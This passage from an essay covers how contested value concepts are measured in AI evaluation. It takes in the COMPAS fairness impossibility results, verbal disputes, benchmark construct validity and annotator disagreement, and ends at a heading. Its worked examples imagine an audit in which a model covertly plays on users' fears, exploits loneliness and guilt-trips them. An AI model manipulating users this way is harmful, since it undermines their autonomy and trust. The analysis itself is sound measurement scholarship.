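If a tool has the same precision and miss rate for two groups with different base rates, the formula gives different false positive rates. For example, a tool might have a precision of 0.7 and a miss rate of 0.3 in two groups of 1,000 people. In group A, 500 people reoffend. The tool correctly flags 350 of them and wrongly flags 150 of the other 500, so the false positive rate is 0.30. In group B, 300 people reoffend. The tool correctly flags 210 of them and wrongly flags 90 of the other 700, so the false positive rate is about 0.13. A person who will not reoffend is more than twice as likely to be labeled high-risk in group A as in group B.

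One can equalize the false positive rates, but only by giving up something else:

| What the two groups share | Precision (A, B) | Miss rate (A, B) | False positive rate (A, B) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Precision and miss rate | 0.70, 0.70 | 0.30, 0.30 | 0.30, 0.13 |
| Both error rates | 0.70, 0.50 | 0.30, 0.30 | 0.30, 0.30 |
| Precision and false positive rate | 0.70, 0.70 | 0.70, 0.30 | 0.13, 0.13 |

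If the tool's error rates are equal across the two groups, a high-risk label is correct 70% of the time in group A and 50% of the time in group B. If its precision and false positive rates are equal instead, it misses 70% of the reoffenders in group A.

In the Broward County data, the base rates were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. If COMPAS had had the same precision and miss rate for each group as ProPublica found for all defendants together, the formula would give false positive rates of about 42% for Black defendants and 26% for white defendants. Most of the gap that ProPublica reported would therefore have appeared even in a tool that met Northpointe's standard exactly.

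Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result for scores that work as probabilities. They asked for calibration within each group, for reoffenders to have the same average score in both groups, and for non-reoffenders to have the same average score in both groups. Call these averages x and y. Calibration makes a group's overall average score equal its base rate, so px + (1 − p)y = p, or

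(1 − p)y = p(1 − x)

If x and y are the same for two groups with different base rates, this can hold for both only when y is 0 and x is 1, so that every reoffender scores 1 and everyone else scores 0. All three requirements are therefore compatible only if the base rates are equal or the predictions are perfect. Nothing in the proof depends on a computer producing the scores, so it applies equally to a judge who estimates risks by instinct. (Some people favour a further conception, demographic parity, which requires the tool to flag the same share of each group. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) cites a proof that this conflicts both with calibration and with equal error rates.)

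### How firm the conflict is

The conflict comes in degrees. Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, consider scores that are calibrated for the population as a whole. They show that a weighted sum of the miscalibration between groups and the imbalances in average scores equals

mean squared error × [P(G | reoffends) − P(G | does not)]

where P(G | reoffends) is the share of reoffenders who belong to group G. They call this product the total unfairness budget. Halving the model's squared error halves the budget, whereas an adjustment that leaves accuracy alone only moves unfairness from one kind to another. In their experiments, many fairness interventions mostly did the latter. The sum can hide things, because unfairness in opposite directions cancels out. But it does suggest that better information about defendants would ease the dispute more than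 another round of adjustments to the same scores.

There are also ways round the theorems. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) describes work by Lazar Reich and Vijaykumar, who give conditions under which the scores can be calibrated while the yes-or-no decisions made from them have equal error rates. The two conceptions then apply to different stages. The paper also proves that equal error rates and equal precision can both be achieved when people change their behaviour in response to the rule. Chouldechova's formula takes the base rates as given, but a rule that affects how many people in each group offend could in principle make those rates equal.

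The base rates themselves are open to question because they count new arrests, not new crimes. According to FBI figures cited by Chouldechova, police solved only 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. If police catch offenders in one group more often than in another, part of the measured difference between the groups will come from policing. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited*, also found a processing error that inflated the overall reoffending rate in ProPublica's data from 36.2% to 45.1%. Correcting it lowers the precision of the scores but hardly changes the false positive and false negative rates, so ProPublica's main finding still holds.

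### Is the argument only about a word?

Both sides of the COMPAS dispute could accept the same figures. One might therefore suspect that they disagree only about the word "fair", and that they could stop arguing if each side used a different word.

In *Verbal Disputes*, the philosopher David Chalmers counts a dispute as verbal when it arises wholly because the parties disagree about what some word in it means. He discusses an example from William James, in which a man runs round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps to the opposite side, always facing him. Whether the man goes round the squirrel depends on what "go round" means. He does if it means passing to the north, east, south and west of the squirrel, but not if it means passing in front of it, to its side and behind it. Once people see that the phrase has these two meanings, they have nothing left to argue about.

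To test for this, he proposes banning the word and seeing whether the parties still disagree about any part of their original question. In the case of Janice's father, the banned word could be "manipulation". People who disagree about Pluto will usually agree once they settle what "planet" means, but they may still disagree about whether Oswald killed Kennedy after settling what "killed" means.

If nobody could call COMPAS "fair", "biased" or anything similar, its critics could still say that courts should not jail people on the basis of a score that wrongly flags Black defendants who would not reoffend nearly twice as often as white defendants who would not. A defender could say that courts should use whatever gives judges the best estimate of each person's risk. The two sides disagree about what courts should do, so their dispute is not merely verbal. But two statisticians who gave courts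 the same advice, and disagreed only about which column of the table to label "fairness", would have nothing left to dispute without the word. Chalmers stresses that whether a dispute over a sentence is verbal or substantive depends on what else the parties agree about.

The substantive version still contains "should". If we ban that too, the parties can try "ought" or "justified", but they will soon run out of synonyms. Chalmers thinks that reflecting on such disputes supports the existence of a special class of primitive concepts, and "ought" is a plausible member. The method can therefore separate a moral disagreement from a linguistic one, but it can't turn the moral disagreement into a question we could answer with statistics.

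Chalmers also imagines that the two people watching the squirrel both use "go round" to mean whatever their community means by it, and that the community has a single meaning. One of them is then wrong, yet the argument seems just as pointless as before. Discovering the correct English meaning of "fair" would therefore be of limited use. If "fair" turned out to mean equal precision, ProPublica would have used the wrong word, but the court would still have to decide whether to use the tool.

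But even a verbal question can have serious consequences. Whether an act counts as "torture" may affect how a court treats it and how the public feels about it, so people have a reason to fight over the word even when they agree about what happened. The word "unfair" has some of the same effect. A company can tolerate a report that its product has unequal false positive rates much more easily than a headline calling the product biased.

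### Negotiating a word

*Disagreement and the Semantics of Normative and Evaluative Terms* (Plunkett and Sundell, 2013) begins with the philosopher R. M. Hare's story of a missionary who lands on an island of cannibals. The missionary and the cannibals both use "good" as their general word of praise, but they apply it to quite different people and actions. They plainly disagree, and philosophers have often inferred from cases like this that both sides must mean the same thing by "good".

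Plunkett and Sundell reject the inference. They think many such arguments are metalinguistic negotiations, in which people who may mean different things by a word are really arguing about how to use it. Plunkett, Sterken and Sundell, in *Generics and Metalinguistic Negotiation*, add that people usually do this implicitly. A critic says that COMPAS is unfair without announcing that "fair" ought to mean equal error rates, and a defender who says it is fair is resisting that definition. They can have a real disagreement even if each is right in their own sense of the word.

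This account fits the cloud picture because it explains how people with different pointers can do more than talk past each other. It also complicates counting uses. If a person calls COMPAS unfair partly because she wants the word to cover such cases, she is proposing how to use the word as well as reporting how she already uses it.

But metalinguistic negotiation can't fully explain value disputes. Marques, in *What Metalinguistic Negotiations Can’t Do*, argues that these negotiations are neither necessary nor sufficient for a genuine disagreement about values. They aren't necessary because the brother and sister could both drop the word "fair" and still want the money to go to different people. They aren't sufficient because two mapmakers can negotiate whether "the Midwest" should include Buffalo without disagreeing about anything of value beyond a tidy map. When values are at stake, one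 still has to explain what makes one proposed use of a word better than another.

### Which conception, and for what

Neither Chouldechova's formula nor the theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues favours one side of the COMPAS dispute. Kleinberg and colleagues explicitly decline to recommend a definition, and Chouldechova writes that fairness is a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one. Their results don't imply that every decision about two groups with different base rates must be unfair. That would follow only if fairness required all the conditions at once, and some of them may not be requirements of fairness.

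Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, argues that most such criteria are not necessary for fairness. He imagines giving each person a coin labelled with its true chance of landing heads, then assigning people at random to two rooms. In room A, 12 people have coins with a 0.75 chance of heads and 8 have coins with a 0.125 chance. In room B, 10 people have a 0.6 chance and 10 have a 0.4 chance. We predict heads for anyone whose chance is above one half. If the coins land heads at exactly their labelled rates, each room has 10 heads, so the base rates are equal.

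The predictions use only the labels, so it is hard to see how they could be unfair to anyone for being in a particular room. Yet the false positive rates are 30% in room A and 40% in room B, the miss rates are 10% and 40%, and the precision is 75% and 60%. Of the eleven statistical criteria that Hedden considers, only calibration holds, and he concludes that it is the only one that might be necessary for fairness. This counts against both ProPublica's conception of fairness and Northpointe's, which was equal precision.

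Hedden's example works well against the view that unequal error rates are unfair by definition, but its implications for courts are less clear. As he acknowledges, people aren't assigned to racial groups at random, and their group can affect both how they live and how often the police arrest them. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute carries a reply that accepts that the criteria aren't necessary in every system, but argues that Hedden's argument doesn't apply to most automated decision systems in use today, some of which may need to satisfy the criteria. Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, points out that in ordinary settings such as hiring, people don't think a lack of calibration makes a decision unfairly biased. If so, even calibration, the one criterion that survives Hedden's argument, is open to dispute. These philosophers all know the arithmetic and still give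 each other reasons for their competing views, much as Gallie would expect.

Hedden also distinguishes the fairness of a prediction from the fairness of what people do with it. A court could keep a well-calibrated score and change the threshold for detention, or a government could keep the score and reform the conditions that make the base rates differ. Chouldechova considers one such use, a simple sentencing rule in which a high-risk label brings a longer sentence. If the label added a year, ProPublica's false positive rates imply that, among defendants who would not reoffend, Black defendants would serve about two and a half months more on average than white defendants. Anyone who thinks punishment should not depend on race has a strong reason to care about false positives under such a rule.

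That reason is weaker when the same score decides who gets a place on a programme that helps people stay out of prison, because a false positive gives someone help he didn't need, while a false negative denies help to someone who needed it. Demographic parity is easier to defend in hiring or university admissions, where the law may require equal proportions from each group, than in a bail hearing. A person could favour a different measure in each of these settings without changing her idea of fairness.

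## Whether a test measures what it names

A person can sensibly want different measures of fairness for bail and hiring, but a company may still publish a single "fairness" score for its model. Whether that score measures fairness is a question of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what it names. Psychologists developed the idea in the 1950s for tests of things like personality, which nobody can observe directly. Anyone can check a kitchen scale with a known weight, but fairness has no agreed standard to check a score against.

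### From a word to a number

*Position* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) adapts a four-level framework that the political scientists Robert Adcock and David Collier published in 2001. The background concept is the full range of meanings associated with a word. The systematized concept is the explicit definition chosen from that range for one measurement. The instrument is whatever produces the numbers, such as instructions for annotators, a trained classifier or a scoring rule, and the measurements are those numbers.

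Their main example is text that demeans social groups. The background concept of "demeaning" includes every group and every idea of what it is to demean one. To systematize it, the builders might first limit the groups to women, people over 40 and people with disabilities. They might then adopt a published definition, under which text is demeaning if it has dehumanizing or offensive associations or otherwise threatens people's sense of security or dignity. This definition is still too loose, because people also disagree about dignity.

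So the builders go on until they reach something an annotator can look for. Researchers often identify such text by particular patterns of language, and Wallach and colleagues list five: equating a group with an animal, calling for its members to be treated like animals, equating it with an object, giving it the qualities of an object, and equating it with a disease. Let c₁ to c₅ be the number of times each pattern occurs in a model's answer. The answer's score is then

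D = c₁ + c₂ + c₃ + c₄ + c₅

An answer that calls older workers "dinosaurs" and "dead wood" scores 2, one for the animal and one for the object. Adding the counts is also part of the definition, and it implies that calling a group "dead wood" is exactly as demeaning as calling it a cancer, which many people would dispute.

At the third level, the builders have to decide who will do the counting. Sociolinguists are good at spotting patterns, members of the three groups may notice things that others miss, and crowdworkers are cheapest. The annotators need written guidelines with examples and counterexamples, and a trial run to find out where the guidelines confuse them. Finally, the builders score a sample of the model's answers. The result depends on the sample, since a model may demean people when asked for jokes but not when asked for recipes.

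Separating the levels lets more people take part in the argument. A woman with a disability might object that the five patterns leave out calling disabled people "inspirational" for doing ordinary things. She is criticizing the definition, and she can do so without reading any code. A programmer who finds a bug that drops c₄ from the sum is criticizing the instrument. The builders could fix either problem without fixing the other.

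### Skipping the definition

Wallach and colleagues think machine-learning researchers often go straight from the background concept to the instrument. Their examples are StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used tests of stereotyping that define a stereotype only in general terms. The crowdworkers who helped build them had to rely on their own understandings, which could conflict. For instance, some people think a true generalization about a group can be a stereotype, and others don't.

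The choice of patterns can change which model scores worse. Suppose two models each write 1,000 answers. Model A equates older people with animals or objects ten times. Model B does so twice, but it also twenty times calls disabled people "inspirational" for catching a bus or buying groceries. By the five patterns, A scores 10 and B scores 2, so A ranks as worse. If the builders add the "inspirational" pattern, A still scores 10 but B scores 22.

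Suppose the builders skip the definition, ask a large panel of annotators "Is this demeaning?" and use the majority answer. If 40% of the panel object to the "inspirational" remarks, none of the twenty counts as demeaning and B looks better. With a different panel, 60% of whom object, B looks worse. The builders would publish either ranking without realizing that their choice of panel had decided it.

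They would also lose the ability to tell mistakes from disagreements. With the five patterns, an annotator who passes over "dead wood" has made an error that a supervisor can point out. Without them, she may have missed the phrase, or she may have read it carefully and not found it demeaning. More training would help if she missed it, but if she disagreed, it would only teach her the supervisor's idea of what is demeaning.

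Leaving a word undefined can be reasonable if the aim is to find out how people use it. But then the builders have a systematized concept, "what most people in this population call demeaning", and they should say so. They would also have to recruit annotators who represent that population, which isn't necessary if the task is only to count animal comparisons accurately.

### Kinds of evidence

Nobody can check a test of demeaning text against the true amount of demeaning text, so its builders have to rely on several kinds of indirect evidence. These are the main ones, with examples that mostly come from Wallach and colleagues:

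| Kind of validity | Question | Example for a test of demeaning text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Content | Does the test cover the important parts of the concept, and only those? | People with disabilities notice that "inspirational" is missing |
| Convergent | Do its scores agree with other good tests of the same or a similar thing? | A trained classifier finds the same patterns in the same answers |
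| Discriminant | Do its scores differ from scores for different things? | Answers that are merely gloomy or rude do not score high |
| Predictive | Do its scores predict related facts outside the test? | High-scoring answers tend to follow requests that mention one of the groups |
| Consequential | What happens when people use the test? | A filter based on the scores blocks disabled people who want help writing about their own lives |

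(Terminology varies. *Measurement to Meaning* (2025), for example, does not treat all the kinds of validity as parts of construct validity.)

Each kind of evidence is harder to interpret when the word is contested. If two tests of demeaning text give different results, one may work badly, or they may use different definitions. If their results agree, both may be right, or both may have left out the same thing. Discriminant validity is hard to judge because demeaning text is often hostile, so a test's scores should be related to those of a hostility test without matching them exactly. Looking at individual questions can help. Ai2's *BenchMIRT*, released in September 2026, audits benchmarks question by question to find out which capabilities they measure.

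Predictive evidence works well for a mathematics test, which should predict how a model does on other mathematics. It's less obvious what a manipulation score should predict. Wallach and colleagues suggest checking whether measurements of demeaning text fit what is already known, that such text is a common source of complaints. The same check could mislead someone building a manipulation test, because people who don't notice that a model is manipulating them don't complain about it, and the most skilful manipulator might have the most satisfied users.

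The psychologist Samuel Messick argued in the 1980s that a test's consequences are part of its validity. If a test's definition of "demeaning" covers only three groups, the test gives builders no reason to reduce insults to a fourth, and members of that group could fairly object that the definition was wrong from the start. Messick's argument seems not to apply to weight, because everyone agrees on what a scale should measure, and a bathroom scale is no less accurate if an airline uses it to embarrass passengers.

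Evidence that a test is valid must also be specific to a particular use. A test that works for an office assistant's emails may fail for a chatbot that writes comedy, so Wallach and colleagues say that anyone who uses a test in a new setting should check its validity again.

### What benchmark builders report

Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks for evidence of construct validity, meaning evidence that a benchmark measures what it claims to measure. They found that 46.6% had no such evidence. About 41% of the benchmarks had a widely agreed definition of what they were measuring, about 37% had a contested one, and about 22% had none.

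The bar for evidence was low. A paper could meet it, for instance, by suggesting that its benchmark's design captured users' intentions better than earlier ones. About a third of the papers compared their results with a human baseline, and a similar share compared them with results from similar benchmarks. Only 16% used error estimates or statistical tests to compare models, so readers of the rest can't easily tell whether a difference between models is real or due to chance.

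These percentages also measure something hard to define. Two reviewers independently read 46 of the papers, and their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. That average covers thirty questions, so it doesn't show how well they agreed about which definitions were contested. I would not treat the difference between 37% and, say, 45% as meaningful, but the general picture is probably right.

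The paper makes eight recommendations. Test builders should define the phenomenon, measure only that, choose representative items, admit the limits of any data they reuse, guard against models having seen the test in training, compare models statistically, analyse the errors models make, and argue explicitly that the test is valid. Several recommendations are especially useful for value words. Bean and colleagues want builders to measure each part of a multi-part concept separately. When raters supply the labels, builders should describe the raters and use metrics that reflect how much their judgments vary.

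They also suggest that where there is no consensus, builders can start by saying what the phenomenon is not, as in "repeating memorised answers is not reasoning". For manipulation, open and honest argument would be an obvious thing to rule out.

But two teams could follow all eight recommendations and still produce incompatible tests of manipulation, one requiring intent and the other not. The checklist would be an improvement because it would make this difference visible, but a buyer would still need another basis for choosing between the tests.

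### When a score becomes the standard

Readers often see a score without its definition. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) observes that models are now compared mainly in press releases and company blog posts, where developers choose which benchmarks to highlight, rather than in peer-reviewed papers. According to *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), benchmarks will also be fundamental to how the EU classifies general-purpose models as posing systemic risks under its AI Act.

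Branford and Kraft (2026) argue in *The Benchmark Trap* that a widely used benchmark can come to be treated as the "ground truth" about what it was supposed to measure. Their example is RealToxicityPrompts, which scores text with an automatic tool called Perspective. Researchers came to accept this as the standard way to classify toxicity, despite the tool's known biases. Convergent evidence then loses much of its value, because a new toxicity test that agrees with the standard will look more valid than one that corrects the standard's mistakes.

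Branford and Kraft also think benchmarks contribute to injustice. They draw on the political philosopher Iris Marion Young, who held that social processes can oppress people even when nobody intends harm. A researcher who uses a popular benchmark is acting reasonably, since reviewers and customers expect it. But when everyone does this, prestige and influence go to the labs that can afford to compete, and smaller labs and marginalized users have little say in what counts as "safe" or "toxic".

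Their claim that the lack of validity evidence makes many benchmarks "largely useless" goes too far, because a test can measure something well even if its creators never showed that it does. Some of their other examples, such as Meta's use of different versions of Llama 4 for different benchmarks, concern developers who gamed a test, which is a separate problem from a bad definition. Their point about standards is stronger, and it applies especially to values. People can find out that a mathematics benchmark is misleading by giving the model other problems, but they have much less to check a toxicity benchmark against once it has become what researchers mean by toxicity.

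### Rankings and levels

The computer scientist Moritz Hardt criticizes benchmarks but has also tried to explain why they work at all. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) reports that he considers them fundamentally broken but fixable, and calls them "the mistake that made machine learning". In an essay and a new book, both titled *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, he argues that benchmarks mainly provide a ranking of models, and that the scores themselves are much less reliable.

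His best evidence comes from image recognition. Researchers built a dataset called ImageNot that matched ImageNet in size but otherwise differed from it as much as possible. When they trained the main ImageNet-era model designs on it from scratch, the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. In *Compass and certificate*, Koyejo describes a 2019 study in which other researchers made a new test set for ImageNet. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the models' ranking barely changed.

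Hardt doesn't think this stability extends to language models. Developers train them on different and largely unknown data, so a worse model may score higher because it was trained more on the kind of task in the test. Benchmarks also combine many tasks into one ranking, and adding weak models can then change which model wins, as adding losing candidates can change the result of an election. Suppose a manipulation benchmark has three tasks, covering trickery, flattery and pressure, and ranks models by their average place. Model A comes first in trickery and flattery and second in pressure, while B comes second, second and first. A's average place is 1.33 and B's is 1.67, so A wins. Then two weak models are added that come third and fourth in trickery and flattery but second and third in pressure. A drops to fourth in pressure and its average becomes 2. B's is still 1.67, so B wins, though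 neither model has changed. Averaging scores instead of places would avoid this, but someone would then have to decide how much a point in flattery should count relative to a point in pressure.

Koyejo recommends asking what stays the same when a test changes: the order of the models, the level of their scores, or the construct being measured. He compares a benchmark that gets the order right to a compass, which can guide developers even if its scores are too high. A certificate that a model is safe to release requires the level of the scores to be meaningful. A misleading benchmark wastes a developer's training run, whereas a wrong certificate mostly harms people who had no part in the measurement.

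Even ranking models on a value word requires a definition of that word. The ImageNet rankings held when the pictures and categories changed, but "correct" meant much the same thing throughout. The two models that demeaned people swapped ranks when the definition changed, even though their answers and the counts stayed the same.

### Making a loose concept exact

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap gave the classic defence of choosing a sharp definition in 1950. He used the term "explication" for replacing an inexact concept with an exact one. For example, people once used "fish" for whales as well as trout, and zoologists replaced this concept with a narrower one that excludes whales. Carnap said the new concept should be similar enough to the old one to replace it in most cases, exact, fruitful (which in science means that it helps us state general laws), and as simple as the other requirements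 allow. He thought an explication could be more or less satisfactory but not strictly right or wrong, because the old concept was too inexact.

On this view, test builders are justified in defining manipulation as intended, covert influence if that definition is useful. Critics would have to show that another definition is more useful. P. F. Strawson objected that replacing an everyday concept doesn't answer the questions people had about the original. Someone who wants to know whether her companion app is manipulating her may not care that it isn't doing so under a definition a laboratory finds useful.

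Bradburn, Cartwright and Fuller (2016), in *A Theory of Measurement*, explain why this problem is worse for some concepts than for others. A pinpoint concept, such as age, refers to a specific feature. They call poverty, health and human welfare Ballung concepts, a term they take from the philosopher and sociologist Otto Neurath, who was thinking of a *Ballungsgebiet*, a congested urban area with no clear edge. A Ballung concept combines many features, often with no central feature that every instance shares, and different ones matter for different uses. It can still have core cases on which everyone agrees. Giving it one precise definition is likely to lose or change some of its meaning.

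They also report an argument from the sociologist Max Weber that shows a weakness in the comparison with fish. Weber thought that physicists can pick whichever concepts turn out to figure in exact laws, but that people who study society have less freedom because we want them to help with the concepts we already live by. A zoologist can drop the old concept of fish without disappointing anyone, but a regulator who asks about manipulation would be disappointed by an answer about a different concept.

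Bradburn and colleagues disagree with Carnap less than they seem to, since they count narrowing a concept as one of three common ways to represent it, along with a table of indicators and a single index number that combines them. They are mainly concerned with the drawbacks of narrowing. Epidemiologists define race by regional heritage and geneticists define it by patterns in the genome. Each definition suits its own research, but the two concepts share only a name, so results about one do not carry over to the other. Research on "manipulation" would face the same difficulty if every laboratory defined it to suit its own work.

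Psychiatry's main American diagnostic manual defines each disorder by a list of criteria, which supposedly helps clinicians agree on who has it. Bradburn and colleagues say the categories are less helpful for research, presumably because patients who meet the same criteria can have different underlying conditions. Similarly, a strict rubric may get annotators to agree on which cases count as manipulation without showing that those cases have much in common.

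The philosopher of science Anna Alexandrova says in The Brains Blog's *Is Well-being a Number?* that researchers mostly test well-being questionnaires against similar questionnaires or readily observable behaviour. She says they leave out philosophical work on what well-being is because they regard it as unscientific. She thinks this turns a philosophical problem into a technical one and hides the value judgments involved. Someone could likewise show that a new fairness benchmark correlates with five others without giving any reason to think that any of the six is based on the right idea of fairness.

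Alexandrova thinks a science of well-being can be value-laden, objective and empirical at once if researchers bring in theories that are less abstract than the grand philosophical ones. This seems a good model for benchmarks, although it won't persuade everyone. Someone who believes that no observation could show what fairness requires won't accept validity evidence as support for a definition of fairness, but could still accept it as evidence that the instrument fits the definition.

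### One definition or the whole cloud

Builders who want to test for manipulation therefore seem to face a dilemma. If they choose one definition, they measure only part of what people mean by "manipulation", but if they try to measure all of it, they have nothing definite to validate.

Suppose an audit of 100 conversations finds 4 in which a model covertly and deliberately plays on someone's fears, 11 in which it covertly exploits loneliness though nobody intended this, and 5 in which it openly guilt-trips the user. A benchmark that counts manipulation only when it is both intentional and covert would give a rate of 4%. Of the hundred people in the earlier example, the 55 who use the word that way would understand this figure correctly. The other 45 would think the model much safer than it is by their own standards, because the rate is 15% for the 25 who require only secrecy and 20% for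 the 20 who count anything that bypasses reasoning.

Adding more test items would not solve this. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) compares benchmarks of "general" ability to a museum in a Sesame Street book that claims to contain everything in the whole wide world, but has a door marked "Everything Else" that leads outside. More items could at least make a benchmark of language skills more complete, but adding thousands of guilt-trips to a manipulation benchmark would not establish whether guilt-trips count as manipulation.

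To judge the content validity of a test of manipulation, one has to know what the test should cover, but people who disagree about whether guilt-trips are manipulation will disagree about that too. Accepting every use of the word would not help, since almost any influence would then count as manipulation.

But parts of a concept like manipulation are definite. People agree on the core cases, so builders can validate a test of those in the ordinary way. A model could easily pass that test and still guilt-trip everyone it talked to, because guilt-tripping isn't a core case. The share of a population that calls something manipulation is also definite, though it measures opinion about manipulation rather than manipulation itself. Builders can also score a model under several definitions side by side. The dilemma is unavoidable only for someone who wants a single number that is exact and covers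 everything the word means.

### Naming the score after the definition

A natural reply is that builders should choose one definition and name the score after it. They would then report "intended covert influence: 4%" and not mention manipulation. Careful readers wouldn't expect the score to include open guilt-trips, and the builders could gather evidence that their benchmark measures what they named. If another team measured all covert influence, whether or not it was intended, and reported 15%, readers would see that the two results don't conflict.

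Naming a test after the definition it uses would fix much of what is wrong with value benchmarks, and it takes almost no effort. It works best when people apply the words in the definition in much the same way, as they mostly do with "equates a group with an animal." "Intended" is harder to apply to a language model, because people disagree about whether a model can intend anything and what would show it. The builders would also have to define "intended," perhaps by counting only cases in which the model's written reasoning mentions the aim. An accurate name would then be even longer, and further from anything the public had asked about.

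An accurate name also doesn't mean that a test measures something worth measuring. A company could choose the definition under which its model looks best, name the score accurately and leave out the 11 lonely users. A critic who objected would have to argue that exploiting loneliness matters for the same reasons as the cases the company counted, and she would probably need the word "manipulation" to explain those reasons. A narrower name makes it easier to argue that the test fits its definition, but builders also have to argue that the definition captures enough of what people care about for the purpose at hand.

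Builders also cannot control how other people interpret a score. Body mass index has an accurate name, since it is a person's mass divided by the square of their height, but people still use it to decide who is underweight or obese, and often as a rough guide to who is healthy. Press releases would probably call a score for intended covert influence "the manipulation score". Builders could therefore keep the familiar word but add the definition, as in "manipulation (intended and covert only)", and publish the score with a few examples of what the test does not count.

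## Disagreement among annotators

Builders who don't want to choose a definition of manipulation can show examples to annotators and ask what they think. The annotators will disagree about some examples, and the builders then have to decide how to handle the different answers. For a long time nearly everyone in machine learning reduced the answers to one label per item. Since about 2021 a growing group of researchers has argued for keeping all the answers, an approach called data perspectivism.

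### How builders make gold labels

*We Need to Consider Disagreement in Evaluation* (Basile, Fell and colleagues, 2021) describes the usual procedure for labeling a dataset. The dataset's builders write instructions designed to maximize agreement, and several annotators label each item. If the annotators still disagree, the builders reconcile the answers by hand or combine them by a rule such as majority vote, and the result becomes the gold label.

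Majority voting works well when an item has a right answer and people make independent mistakes. If three people each have an 80% chance of correctly saying whether a photo contains a cat, their majority will be right about 90% of the time.

Majority voting works differently for the hundred people who judged manipulation. Only the salesman's hidden appeal to fear got more than half the votes, so the gold labels would be "yes" for the salesman and "no" for the app, the guilt-trip and the open argument. These labels exactly match the definition held by the 55, for whom manipulation must be intended and covert, so the builders would have adopted a strict definition without writing it down. A model that applied this definition would score 100% on the four cases, while one that agreed with the 25 would score 75% and one that agreed with the 20 would score 50%.

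Few benchmarks ask a hundred people about each item. If three annotators came from a large population with the same mix of views, their majority would call the app manipulative about 43% of the time. The gold label would then depend a good deal on which three people labeled the item.

A set of majority labels can also differ from every individual annotator's labels. Cabitza, Campagner and Basile (2023), in *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing*, mention a study in which 13 radiologists diagnosed 427 images. No radiologist agreed with the majority on more than 89% of them.

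### Keeping every label

Basile and colleagues attributed disagreement to differences between annotators, ambiguity in the items, and the circumstances in which people answer, since the same person may answer differently on another day. They argued that evaluations should account for all three. Other researchers had proposed testing models only on items that annotators agreed about. For a value word, this would mean testing only the core of the concept.

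Two years later Cabitza and colleagues distinguished weak perspectivism from strong perspectivism. In the weak form, researchers collect many labels for each item but may still reduce them to one, while in the strong form they keep the labels separate when they train or test a model. The difference matters because a team could publish all hundred answers about the companion app and still score models against the majority's "no", in which case the disagreement would have no effect on the score.

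Researchers seem to have commonly evaluated models against averaged labels. Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues (2024), in *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift*, cite a finding that even most perspectivist papers still did this. They think the underlying problem is that a model usually has to give one answer, and researchers have few ways to judge that answer except by comparing it with an average. Xu and Jurgens (2026), in *Beyond Consensus*, surveyed over 110 papers and found a gradual move from predicting a consensus to predicting the answers of individuals and groups, and whole distributions of answers.

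### Scoring a model against a soft label

The simplest alternative to a gold label is a soft label, which records the share of annotators who gave each answer. For the companion app, the soft label is 45% yes and 55% no. The model also has to give a probability for each answer, and the builders measure how far these probabilities are from the annotators' shares.

For several years the standard measure was cross-entropy. If p is the share of people who say yes and q is the model's prediction of that share, the cross-entropy is

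−[p ln q + (1 − p) ln(1 − q)]

and lower is better. Here are three predictions for the app, where p is 0.45:

| Predicted share of "yes" | Verdict by majority vote | Cross-entropy | Manhattan distance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.45 | Right | 0.69 | 0 |
| 0.55 | Wrong | 0.71 | 0.20 |
| 0.10 | Right | 1.09 | 0.70 |

By majority vote, the model that predicts 0.10 is right and the one that predicts 0.55 is wrong, because most annotators said no. But 0.55 is much closer to the share who said yes, and the model that predicts it scores better on cross-entropy.

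When people disagree, even a perfect prediction has a cross-entropy above zero. The perfect prediction for the app scores 0.69. If everyone had said yes and a model had predicted 90%, it would have scored 0.11, which looks better even though the prediction was off. The Manhattan distance in the last column avoids this problem by adding up the gaps between the predicted and actual shares, so a perfect prediction always scores zero.

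The organisers of LeWiDi, a series of competitions on learning with disagreement, dropped cross-entropy for the latest edition, in 2025, because earlier work had found it counterintuitive in several ways (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025, *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives*). They used Manhattan distance for labels with no order. For ratings on a scale, they used Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the predicted ratings would have to move to match the real ones.

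One of their items shows why the order of the ratings matters. Steve says "hi!" and someone answers "hi". Four people rated how sarcastic the answer was, from 1 to 6, and gave it 1, 3, 1 and 2. If one model predicts that everybody will say 2 and another predicts that everybody will say 6, the Manhattan distances between their predictions and the actual ratings are fairly close, at 1.5 and 2. The Wasserstein distances are 0.75 and 4.25, because this measure takes into account how much further 6 is than 2 from the ratings people gave.

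### The same split can divide different people

A soft label doesn't show who disagreed. Suppose a companion app makes users feel guilty for logging off and flatters them before asking them to pay, and half of its users call each practice manipulation. Each practice then has a soft label of 50–50. If the same people object to both, half the users have no complaint. If each user objects to exactly one, every user has a complaint. If the two opinions are unrelated, about a quarter of users have no complaint.

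The company would have reason to respond differently in each case. Stopping the flattery would leave the share of users with a complaint at 50% if the same people object to both practices, but would reduce it from 100% to 50% if different people object to each. A model could predict both soft labels perfectly without helping to distinguish these cases.

Entrants in the 2023 competition had already run into this problem. *iLab at SemEval-2023 Task 11 Le-Wi-Di* (2023) describes a model that predicted each annotator's answers but did no better on the official measures than a simpler baseline. The team argued that those measures captured the overall amount of disagreement and that the field needed other measures for individual perspectives. Basile and colleagues also describe a polarization index, which compares agreement within groups of annotators with agreement between the groups. It is high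 when members of each group agree with each other but the groups differ. Calculating it requires a record of who gave which label.

### Predicting each annotator

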